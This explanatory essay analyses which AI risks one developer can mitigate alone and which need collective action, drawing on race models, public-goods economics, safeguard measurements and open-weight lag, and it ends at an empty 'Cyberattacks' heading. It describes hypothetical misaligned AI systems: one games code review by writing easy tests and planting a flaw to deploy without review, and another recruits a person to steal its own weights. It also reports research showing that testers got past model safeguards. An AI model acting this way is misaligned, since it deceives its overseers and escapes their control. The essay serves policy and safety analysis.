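# Which AI risks a single developer can mitigate alone and which need collective action

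## Four kinds of AI risk and who is in a position to act

Some harms that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause depend mainly on how one company builds and releases its model. Others depend on what many companies, their customers and governments do, so even a very careful company could not prevent them alone. The difference matters to anyone who regulates an AI company, works for one or reads its promises, because a promise gives little assurance if the company lacks the power to keep it.

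The main companies involved are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Most people use models only through a system, which wraps one or more models in other software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on AI risk for governments, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat interface and web access to several models.

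### What a frontier developer controls

Bengio and colleagues split the making of such a system into six stages, which run from collecting data, through two rounds of training, to integration with other software, deployment and monitoring after release. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages. A frontier developer does the bulk of the work on its own models, though, and that gives it a long list of levers:

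- Training. The developer picks the data and can filter out passages that contain dangerous knowledge. In the second round of training it rewards some outputs and penalises others, for instance to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.
- Testing. Its staff can measure whether a model has dangerous abilities, and can attack their own safeguards to see whether they hold. (A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model, such as a filter or an access limit.)
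- Release. It can ship a model, delay it or drop it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count a willingness to delay or abandon a system as part of what responsible development means.
- Access. It can reserve risky abilities for vetted users, monitor for abuse and close accounts.
- Security. It decides how hard the weights are to steal. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, want to limit the number of people who can reach the weights on their own. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means in that paper an AI that does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.)
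- Price, which affects who uses the model and how heavily.
- Publication: which research the company shares, including safety methods that rivals could copy, and whether it publishes the weights themselves.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody monitors it. Other developers can also copy abilities from a model that stays on its maker's own servers. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

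A developer has much less control over what happens beyond its own models. It does not decide what its rivals train or release. It has partial control over its customers' systems. If a company builds a customer-service chatbot on the developer's model, the developer can set terms of use and cut the company off, but the company designs the product, chooses its tools and data, and deploys it to people the developer never deals with. Companies can lobby, but legislatures and courts decide the law. No developer decides how employers will respond to cheap cognitive work or whether people will keep trusting what they read.

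### Misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural harms

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who uses one to attack critical infrastructure.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues ends its developer did not intend and acts in ways it has enough information to know are unwanted. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes code and earns a reward for every change that is deployed after human review. The developer wants good code, but the training rewards getting changes through review. So the system takes shortcuts that reviewers are unlikely to notice and writes tests that its code will easily pass. Once the developer trusts it and gives it more permissions and less oversight, it plants a flaw that lets it deploy code without review.

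An accident is harm caused by error rather than by a malicious user or a system working against its developer's intent. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) running a power grid might overload a transmission line and cause a blackout because it had no information that the line needed maintenance.

The grid controller and the code writer differ in the information they have. Shah and colleagues say a system "knows" the reason for a harmful output if that reason lies somewhere in the system or its training, even if the model could not put it into words. If the reason lies in the outside world, the harm is an accident. For example, a chatbot might joke about death to a user at a funeral without having been told about the funeral. This is an accident because inspecting the chatbot would not have revealed the problem. The distinction affects who can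 act, because misalignment is a property of the model and its developer can in principle look for it by examining the model on given inputs. The other three kinds require examining the setting in which people use the model. Whether anyone can examine a very capable model well remains an open problem.

Structural harm arises from incentives and the interaction of many actors, with no single system or person at fault. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and missiles, a state could fear losing that ability and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis. This could happen without anyone misusing an AI system or any system failing, and the fighting might not involve AI at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible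 the scenario is.

### Where the division came from

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most discussion of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. They objected that both categories look only at the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Their historical example was the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped cause a war that few of them had sought, even though the railways worked as their builders intended. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the example is useful as long as they could have had this effect.

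The objection rests on what would have happened if one agent had behaved differently. In cases of misuse or accident, there is usually one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, who could have made the harm much less likely by acting differently. In a structural case, one agent can change its behaviour without changing the level of risk much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

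Zwetsloot and Dafoe also looked for structural causes in an event that seemed to be a plain accident. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigations later showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that better engineering alone would not have been enough. Competition helps to explain the engineers' decision, but Uber could still have left the brake on, so the case also seems to show that a structural cause does not prove a company was helpless.

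Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper, which Dafoe also co-wrote, reworked the scheme into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. "Mistakes" are what the definitions above call accidents. In 2019 "accident" had covered any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, and Shah and colleagues divided that category by whether the system had the information to know better. They attribute misuse to an adversarial user, misalignment to an adversarial AI system, mistakes to the complexity of the real world, and structural risks to factors such as incentives and culture. Because this scheme groups risks by the kind of remedy, it is better for working out who can act than a list of topics such as "cyber" or "biology". They define structural risk with almost the same counterfactual as in 2019, as harm that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one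 system's safety controls would have prevented. The paper covers only misuse and misalignment in depth.

Bengio and colleagues instead divide AI risks into three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malfunctions" covers both unreliable output and loss of control over an AI system, so the grid controller and the code writer would fall into the same category although they call for quite different work. "Systemic" is also ambiguous, since the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whereas Bengio and colleagues mean risks that result from widespread use of AI across society.

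The term "accident" is also a problem, because some people take it to mean that nobody was to blame. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, pointed out in a comment on the online essay *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. "Structural" is the term that suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Another reader of the essay suggested that negligence sits somewhere between accident and misuse. That seems right, and it would include a company that skips a test it knows it should run.

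Real cases will often involve more than one kind of risk. Shah and colleagues say their areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. Better training might have prevented the misalignment, monitoring might have caught the conversation, and tighter security might have stopped the theft. The developer can take all three measures, but finding and prosecuting the accomplice is work for the police.

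Reducing one kind of AI risk can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for reducing misalignment plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a well-aligned system does what its operators want, even if their aims are terrible. They add that, in principle, some approaches need not do so. Their argument concerns hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. For today's systems, they say only that the same tradeoff might exist, with less at stake.

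### Externalities, public goods and collective action

Three ideas from economics explain why a company may do too little about a risk even when it could do more, and why doing more may not help.

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who are not party to it, such as pollution from a factory. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured the people in the car, who were in some sense customers, but also pedestrians, who were not. With AI, the outsiders may be the main victims. When a court buys software that estimates how risky a defendant would be before trial, its errors harm the defendant. A company has weak reasons to spend money preventing harms like these, because it doesn't pay for them. It does have selfish reasons to do much other safety work, since customers, lawsuits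 and regulators can make a dangerous product expensive for the company.

A public good, such as street lighting, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that people can use even if they do not pay. This makes free riding a problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates with an example. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Sally pays for all of it, Bob gains 100 and she loses 50. If she pays nothing, Bob would lose 50 by paying alone. Bob therefore does better not to pay, whatever Sally does. The same is true for Sally, so they get no station.

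Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply this to AI. The benefits of safety spread to everyone, while each company pays for its own measures, so markets may supply too little. This argument fits some safety work better than others. A published method for testing models is close to a pure public good, but a chatbot that makes fewer errors is largely something its maker can sell. One party may also provide a public good alone if the good is worth more to it than the full cost. If the station were worth 200 to Bob, he would pay the 150 himself and still gain 50. Blomquist and colleagues think some states may have enough at stake in AI safety to provide it whatever others contribute.

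A public good does not always need a government, either. In Econlib's *Public Goods and Externalities*, the economist Tyler Cowen writes that private owners ran lighthouses off the coast of nineteenth-century England. They could not charge passing ships, so they sold the service to the merchants of the nearby port, who had trouble attracting ships without it. Cowen concedes that such bargains can fail when too many parties are involved or one of them holds out for better terms.

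In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if all acted, but each loses by acting alone. Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies could face one. Each cuts back its safety work to move faster, and once all have done so, their relative positions are about the same but their products are riskier. They assume that being first is an advantage, but admit that it may not be, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. Some collective action problems are best left unsolved. For example, companies in a price war would all like it to stop, but their customers benefit from the lower prices.

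Three practical questions follow. The first is whether one developer can reduce a given risk, or whether the harm would arrive anyway through someone else. The second is whether a developer's published safety document covers the gravest dangers or the ones its staff can most easily reduce. The third is whom the public should ask for the rest when the developer cannot do enough, whether its customers, its competitors, a regulator, or several governments together. The developer remains responsible even when others are asked to act. Blomquist and colleagues insist that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states, which have far more power than anyone else to make development safe.

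## How to test whether one developer can reduce a risk

Blomquist and colleagues warn of two opposite ways to waste effort on AI safety. People can press individual firms about a problem that only international coordination would solve, or they can negotiate an international agreement about something each firm could do by itself. To avoid both mistakes, someone has to estimate how much one developer's choices change the total risk. This can be done in five steps:

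1. Name the harm and the period. "Misuse" is too vague to assess, but "an AI-assisted attack on a power grid within two years" is specific enough.
2. Estimate the total risk from all developers over that period. A developer that looks only at its own models can't tell whether its share is large or small.
3. Work out how the developers' efforts combine, because sometimes every effort counts and sometimes only the best or the worst one does.
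4. Ask how rivals and attackers would respond if one developer became more careful.
5. Compare the total risk with and without that developer's extra care, after those responses, and give a verdict.

The test has four possible verdicts: the developer can remove most of the risk (say, more than half), remove only its own share, only delay the harm, or do little. Nobody has reliable probabilities for harms of this kind, so the worked examples below use invented ones.

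### How separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that public goods follow a summation rule, in which society gets the total of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, society gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person makes one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it gets only the largest, as when many people attempt something everyone needs and only one has to succeed.

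The rule affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply a weakest-link good less than a summation good, and a best-shot good more. Someone who contributes too little to a weakest-link good reduces the benefit for everyone, including themselves, while someone who expects another person to make the largest contribution to a best-shot good can contribute nothing and lose nothing. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for these predictions in laboratory tests.

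The economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) similarly sorts global public goods into "single best efforts", "weakest links" and "aggregate efforts". Anomaly (2009), in a review also titled *Why Cooperate?*, gives examples. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good because it needs every country. Slowing climate change takes an aggregate effort by many countries but not all of them, since Monaco, for example, emits too little to matter. Deflecting an asteroid would take a single best effort, and Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* argues that one country would have reason enough to pay for it alone. Anomaly is less confident about single best efforts in general, because leaders would prefer that another capable country paid. Both views could be right, since a country that expects no help may well pay, but several countries that could each afford it may waste time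 waiting for one another.

All three rules apply to AI, sometimes to different parts of one problem. Finding a reliable way to check a model for hidden aims would be a best shot, since one laboratory's success could serve everyone who learned of it. Blomquist and colleagues also class advances in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification) as best shots. Getting companies to use such a method is closer to summation, because each company that adopts it removes some risk. Keeping a dangerous ability away from a determined attacker is closer to the weakest link, because the attacker will look for the developer with the poorest safeguards.

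Hirshleifer's relative optimism about weakest links may not apply to this last case, because it depends on the weakest party wanting the shared effort to succeed. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that would lose little in an attack, has no strong reason to improve.

### Five developers at 2% each

Suppose that any one of several developers could cause a certain disaster alone, and that their chances are independent, so that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. If developer *i* has a probability pᵢ of causing the disaster, it avoids doing so with probability 1 − pᵢ. The chance that all of them avoid it is the product of those numbers, so the total risk is

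R = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means "multiply together for every developer".

If five developers each pose a 2% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one of them cuts its risk to zero, perhaps by leaving the field, the total falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. That developer has removed about a fifth of the total risk, so the verdict is "only its own share".

That assumes the other four carry on as before. They might hire the departing company's engineers, compete for its customers and rush their next models, raising the risk at each to 2.5%. The total is then 1 − 0.975⁴, which is 9.6% again. An increase of half a percentage point at each rival cancels the whole gain and changes the verdict to "do little".

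Safety research differs because other developers can use it too. If one developer invents a method that halves the risk from a model and uses it only on its own, the total risk falls from 9.6% to 8.7%. If all five use it, the total falls to 4.9%. A company therefore reduces the total more by getting every developer to adopt such a method than by making its own model perfectly safe. But its rivals decide whether to adopt the method, and they are more likely to do so if it is cheap or improves their products. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which some safety work, such as making systems more reliable, also makes them more capable. Publishing that work may speed up the companies it was meant to make safer.

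### Attackers who can switch models

With misuse, attackers choose which developer's model to use, so adding up shares is no longer enough. Suppose one model gives attackers a 10% chance a year of carrying out a certain attack. The expected number of attacks over two years is 0.20. If the developer adds safeguards that stop 95% of them and attackers have no other suitable model, the expected number falls to 0.01.

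If an equally capable model without safeguards, such as an open-weight model, appears after eight months, the expected number of attacks is about 0.003 in the first eight months and 0.133 in the following sixteen, or roughly 0.14 in total. The safeguards reduce the two-year risk by about a third, and all of that reduction occurs before the second model appears.

The test fixes a period at the start because the same safeguards remove 95% of the risk over eight months but only about 6% over ten years. The sensible verdict is "only delay". Delay can still be worth a lot if someone uses the time, for instance if the grid's operators repair the flaws that attackers would have exploited, but it is worth much less if the attackers simply wait. The figure of 0.14 is right only if an attack stopped in the first eight months never happens. If every attacker who was stopped tries again with the new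 model, the two-year total goes back to almost 0.20.

The case is harder when two developers already offer equally capable models without safeguards. If only one adds safeguards, attackers use the other model and the expected number of attacks stays at 0.20. If both add them, the number falls to 0.01. The risk that one model adds to what other available models already pose is its marginal risk, and some developers' safety frameworks contain clauses that depend on it. Here the marginal risk of each model is zero, although the two companies could prevent nearly all the harm together. If a developer finds that its safeguards would do little on their own, that can be a reason to seek an agreement as well as a reason to work on something else.

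### Racing rivals

The rise to 2.5% in the earlier example was an assumption, and game theory can help somewhat in judging whether rivals would respond that way. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

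A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a success is worth 1 to the winner. When another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The expected loss is the added chance of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), and the risk of disaster is then 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is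 at least *en*.

Risk therefore rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as µ grows, because a large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
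|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk of disaster because it gives a team that learns it is weak a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close a reason to cut its precautions. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to 1. At *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster. Halving *e* cuts the risk for five uninformed teams from 60% to 20%.

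In the model, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. But Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find fragmentation dangerous in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, because splitting a fixed pool among more firms moves spending towards speed.

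Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens if one team is careful whatever the others do, but it can be calculated from their equations. With two uninformed teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team commits to complete safety and the other believes it, the second team's best reply is to raise its own safety to about 0.82, because it can beat a slower opponent without giving up as much safety. The second team then wins two times in three, and the risk of disaster falls to about 12%. Here one team's restraint makes its rival safer, which is the reverse of the 2.5% example.

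This result depends on the commitment being believable, because once the second team has relaxed, the first would gain by secretly cutting its own precautions. The model is also very simple, with each team choosing once and the race having a single finishing line. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead.

### When a rival will reciprocate

Askell and colleagues set out more general conditions for restraint to spread. They say that a company "cooperates" if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and "defects" if it doesn't. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both companies cooperate, *b* its payoff when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects against a cooperator, and *d* when both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

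*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In the model, five things make cooperation more likely. The first is trust, which raises *p*. The other four are a larger shared gain from cooperation (*a*), a smaller loss for a company that cooperates when its rival doesn't (*b*), a smaller reward for exploiting a careful rival (*c*), and a worse outcome when everyone cuts corners (*d*).

Let *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. Cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1, so the company defects however much it trusts its rival. Suppose liability law takes 2 away from a company that cuts corners while its competitor does not, so that *c* = 2. Cooperating is then better whenever *p* is above one half, so trust can now change the company's decision even if the company is no more public-spirited than before. Askell and colleagues think similar pressure from courts, regulators and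 customers explains why drug companies don't generally race to the bottom on safety, even though they also gain from reaching the market early.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real companies cooperate to varying degrees, may defect without realising it and may disagree about whether someone has kept a promise. Treating the race as a single decision probably makes cooperation look less likely than it is, since companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate against defection.

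*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the repeated case. Two firms continuously adjust their speed while a safety threshold, which could represent progress in safety research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the danger is low enough, they keep racing. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain a pace that safety research can match. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

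They give a numerical example from this intermediate range, in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival never slows down, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a firm that maximises profit will race. Slowing down would give the world a short safe period and lose the firm its lead, so the verdict would be "only delay". If the rival reciprocates, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety. The answer in this case depends entirely on the fourth step of the test, for which outsiders usually have the least evidence.

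Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. A long gap between building a model and deploying it lets a firm gain a bigger lead before its rival can react. Information increases the danger in the 2013 model because teams choose their precautions once, so information only affects how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, which is more realistic on this point because real developers revise their plans constantly. Disclosing that a race is close could still make the leader less careful.

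### Where the test can mislead

The formula for total risk assumes that the companies' risks are independent, which is probably its weakest assumption. Developers that use similar training methods may share the same flaws. In the extreme case, a single flaw causes a disaster at all five companies or at none. The total risk is then 2%, not 9.6%, and one company's departure doesn't change it. A company that finds the flaw and tells the others how to fix it could remove the entire 2%. Shared flaws therefore reduce the benefit of a developer's own caution and increase the benefit of publishing its research.

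Risks can also overlap because companies are developing the same technology. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model, disaster occurs as if the technology had crossed an unknown threshold. Only the most advanced firm can be the first to cross it, so a follower adds no danger while it develops what the leader has already built safely. Adding the two firms' risks together would count the same danger twice. If two firms are equally advanced and one stops, the risk stays the same as long as the other continues.

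For the second and third steps, knowing how developers' risks compare is more useful than having a precise figure for any of them. Precise figures are hard to get, as Askell and colleagues describe the ability to measure an AI system's expected harm as extremely limited. But if five independent developers pose equal risks, one of them can remove about 20% of the total risk whether each poses a 0.1% risk or a 2% risk, and about 12% even if each poses a 20% risk.

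The level of risk matters much more for predicting how a rival will respond. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post from August 2026, calculates when two rivals could keep to an agreement to pause. If winning is worth *W* and a disaster costs *D*, neither gains by breaking the pause once the chance of disaster exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50% if the disaster is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. Even above the threshold, each side still wants to race if the other races. One reader objected that a decision-maker who hopes AI will save them from dying of old age may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold. Two people who disagree only about *W*, *D* and the chance of disaster could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a rival would reciprocate.

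A developer may also influence others by example, which a calculation of its own share leaves out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately, but it added to their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of ending it. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

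Both of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. The evidence that restraint can spread is modest because the players were not companies and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The results also suggest that a careful company that falls behind may make its rivals feel secure enough to be careful too, but will be under more pressure to abandon its own caution.

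Finally, developers rarely pose equal risks. Suppose one company poses an 8% risk and four others pose 0.5% each. The total is 9.8%, close to the 9.6% in the first example. But if the largest contributor cuts its risk to zero, the total falls to 2.0%, so this company can remove most of the risk alone. Each of the others could remove less than half a percentage point. The company with the most advanced model may well pose the largest share of the risk, and a comfortable lead gives it time for precautions that would be harder to take in a close race.

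If the leading company stops and the second company continues, the second will eventually reach the same level and create the same risk. If the second company is eight months behind, the leader delays the risk by about eight months by stopping, just as the developer with good safeguards did in the misuse example.

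## Misuse: when attackers can switch to another model

In the invented example above, safeguards that stopped 95% of attacks cut the two-year risk by only about a third, because attackers later switched to an unguarded model. How much a real developer can reduce the risk depends on how well its safeguards work and how soon an equally capable model without them becomes available. It also depends on the harm, since breaking into a bank's network takes a much stronger model than writing a scam email.

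### Filters, vetting and bans

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's safeguards against people who want help with biological or chemical weapons. Classifiers screen conversations, though trusted users can get exemptions. Outsiders can earn rewards for reporting ways past the filters, and staff collect information about how people try to defeat the filters.

The best published measurements are for classifiers, separate models that read what a user sends or what the main model writes and block whatever looks dangerous. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested them at Anthropic with 10,000 machine-written attempts to extract dangerous answers from one of the company's models. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by about 24% and the refusal rate for ordinary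 requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had got past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Good safeguards therefore seem to stop casual users and slow down experts, which is most useful against people who lack the skill to cause a catastrophe without help.

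A strict filter also hinders people who defend computer networks, because looking for a flaw to repair it is much like looking for one to exploit it. Some developers therefore check who the user is. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to the news article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic recently merged its two programmes for vetted users into three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Vetting lets a developer keep its public filters strict, but there is little evidence on how many attackers vetting keeps out, and a criminal could steal a vetted user's password.

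A developer that spots misuse can also close the account and warn the police, other developers or the intended victims. The effect of a ban is hard to measure because the developer can no longer see what the user does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from October 2025, reports that some of the groups OpenAI had banned appeared to be using other companies' models as well, so the ban was probably only an inconvenience for them.

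### Protecting the weights from theft

Filters, vetting and bans work only while the model stays on the developer's servers. A thief who copies the weights escapes all of them.

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues described 38 ways to attack a company that holds weights, and five security levels (SL), each meant to stop a stronger attacker:

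- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who attack opportunistically and spend little on any one target.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and malicious insiders.
- SL4: the standard operations of leading state hacking agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

An attacker of the last kind might spend up to $1 billion on a single theft and use a thousand experts and the legal powers of a state. Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet withstand such an attack. Some of the necessary defences did not exist, and a company would probably need its government's security agencies to help build and run them.

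That still seems to be true. Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends roughly SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. It lists security against the best-resourced attackers under "moonshot" research. So one developer can protect its weights from most criminals, but it can only make theft slower and more expensive for a determined state. A state that stole a model might well keep it secret, and ordinary criminals would then be no closer to having it.

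### How soon an open-weight model catches up

Attackers don't need to steal a model if they can download one that is nearly as good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares leading open-weight models with closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each one's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026.

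*How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models' lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. If so, an attacker with an unusual task may find open-weight models weaker than their public scores suggest.

There are more direct measurements for cyberattacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The testers also ran models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as a closed model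 nearly seven months older. The network had no active defenders, which makes it easier to attack than a well-protected real one. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It rates the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, which Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places six to seven months behind on cyber ability.

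These models have weak safeguards. Testers at the British government's AISI found that safeguards barely hindered their work on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models, though this doesn't show that more skilled attackers would fail too. Fasano and colleagues published through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result for GLM-5.3 is consistent with what AISI found for GLM-5.2.

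Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cyber risk, but it still lost control of the model once it released them.

The lag can be put into the two-year calculation. Suppose that attacks are equally likely in every month and that attackers who fail don't try again. If safeguards stop a share *e* of attacks, and an unguarded model arrives after *L* months of a period of *T* months, the safeguards remove

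*e* × *L* / *T*

of the total risk. With *e* at 95% and *T* at 24 months, they remove 16% if the lag is four months and 28% if it is seven. Improving the safeguards from 95% to 99% adds less than one percentage point in the four-month case, while a single extra month of lag adds four. A developer with good filters may therefore gain more from guarding its weights, or from making its model harder to copy through distillation, than from perfecting the filters. Governments can affect the lag too, for instance through export rules on chips.

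### Are safeguards pointless if another model lacks them?

Critics sometimes argue that safeguards only annoy honest users, because attackers will switch to another model. Cost is no obstacle to switching. AISI put the price of one long run on its simulated network at about $85 with a closed model from Anthropic, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some attackers will still fail to switch, out of ignorance or lack of skill, but they are probably not the most dangerous ones.

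The objection that attackers can switch to another model is weaker when defenders use the delay before a comparable one is available. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A developer can lengthen this period by giving defenders a model before releasing it to the public. The defenders' head start may then be longer than the gap between public releases.

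If every developer accepted the objection, there would be no delay in which to prepare, as in the earlier example of two equally capable models without safeguards. But the objection is largely right when nobody is preparing and attackers are patient.

### Cyberattacks

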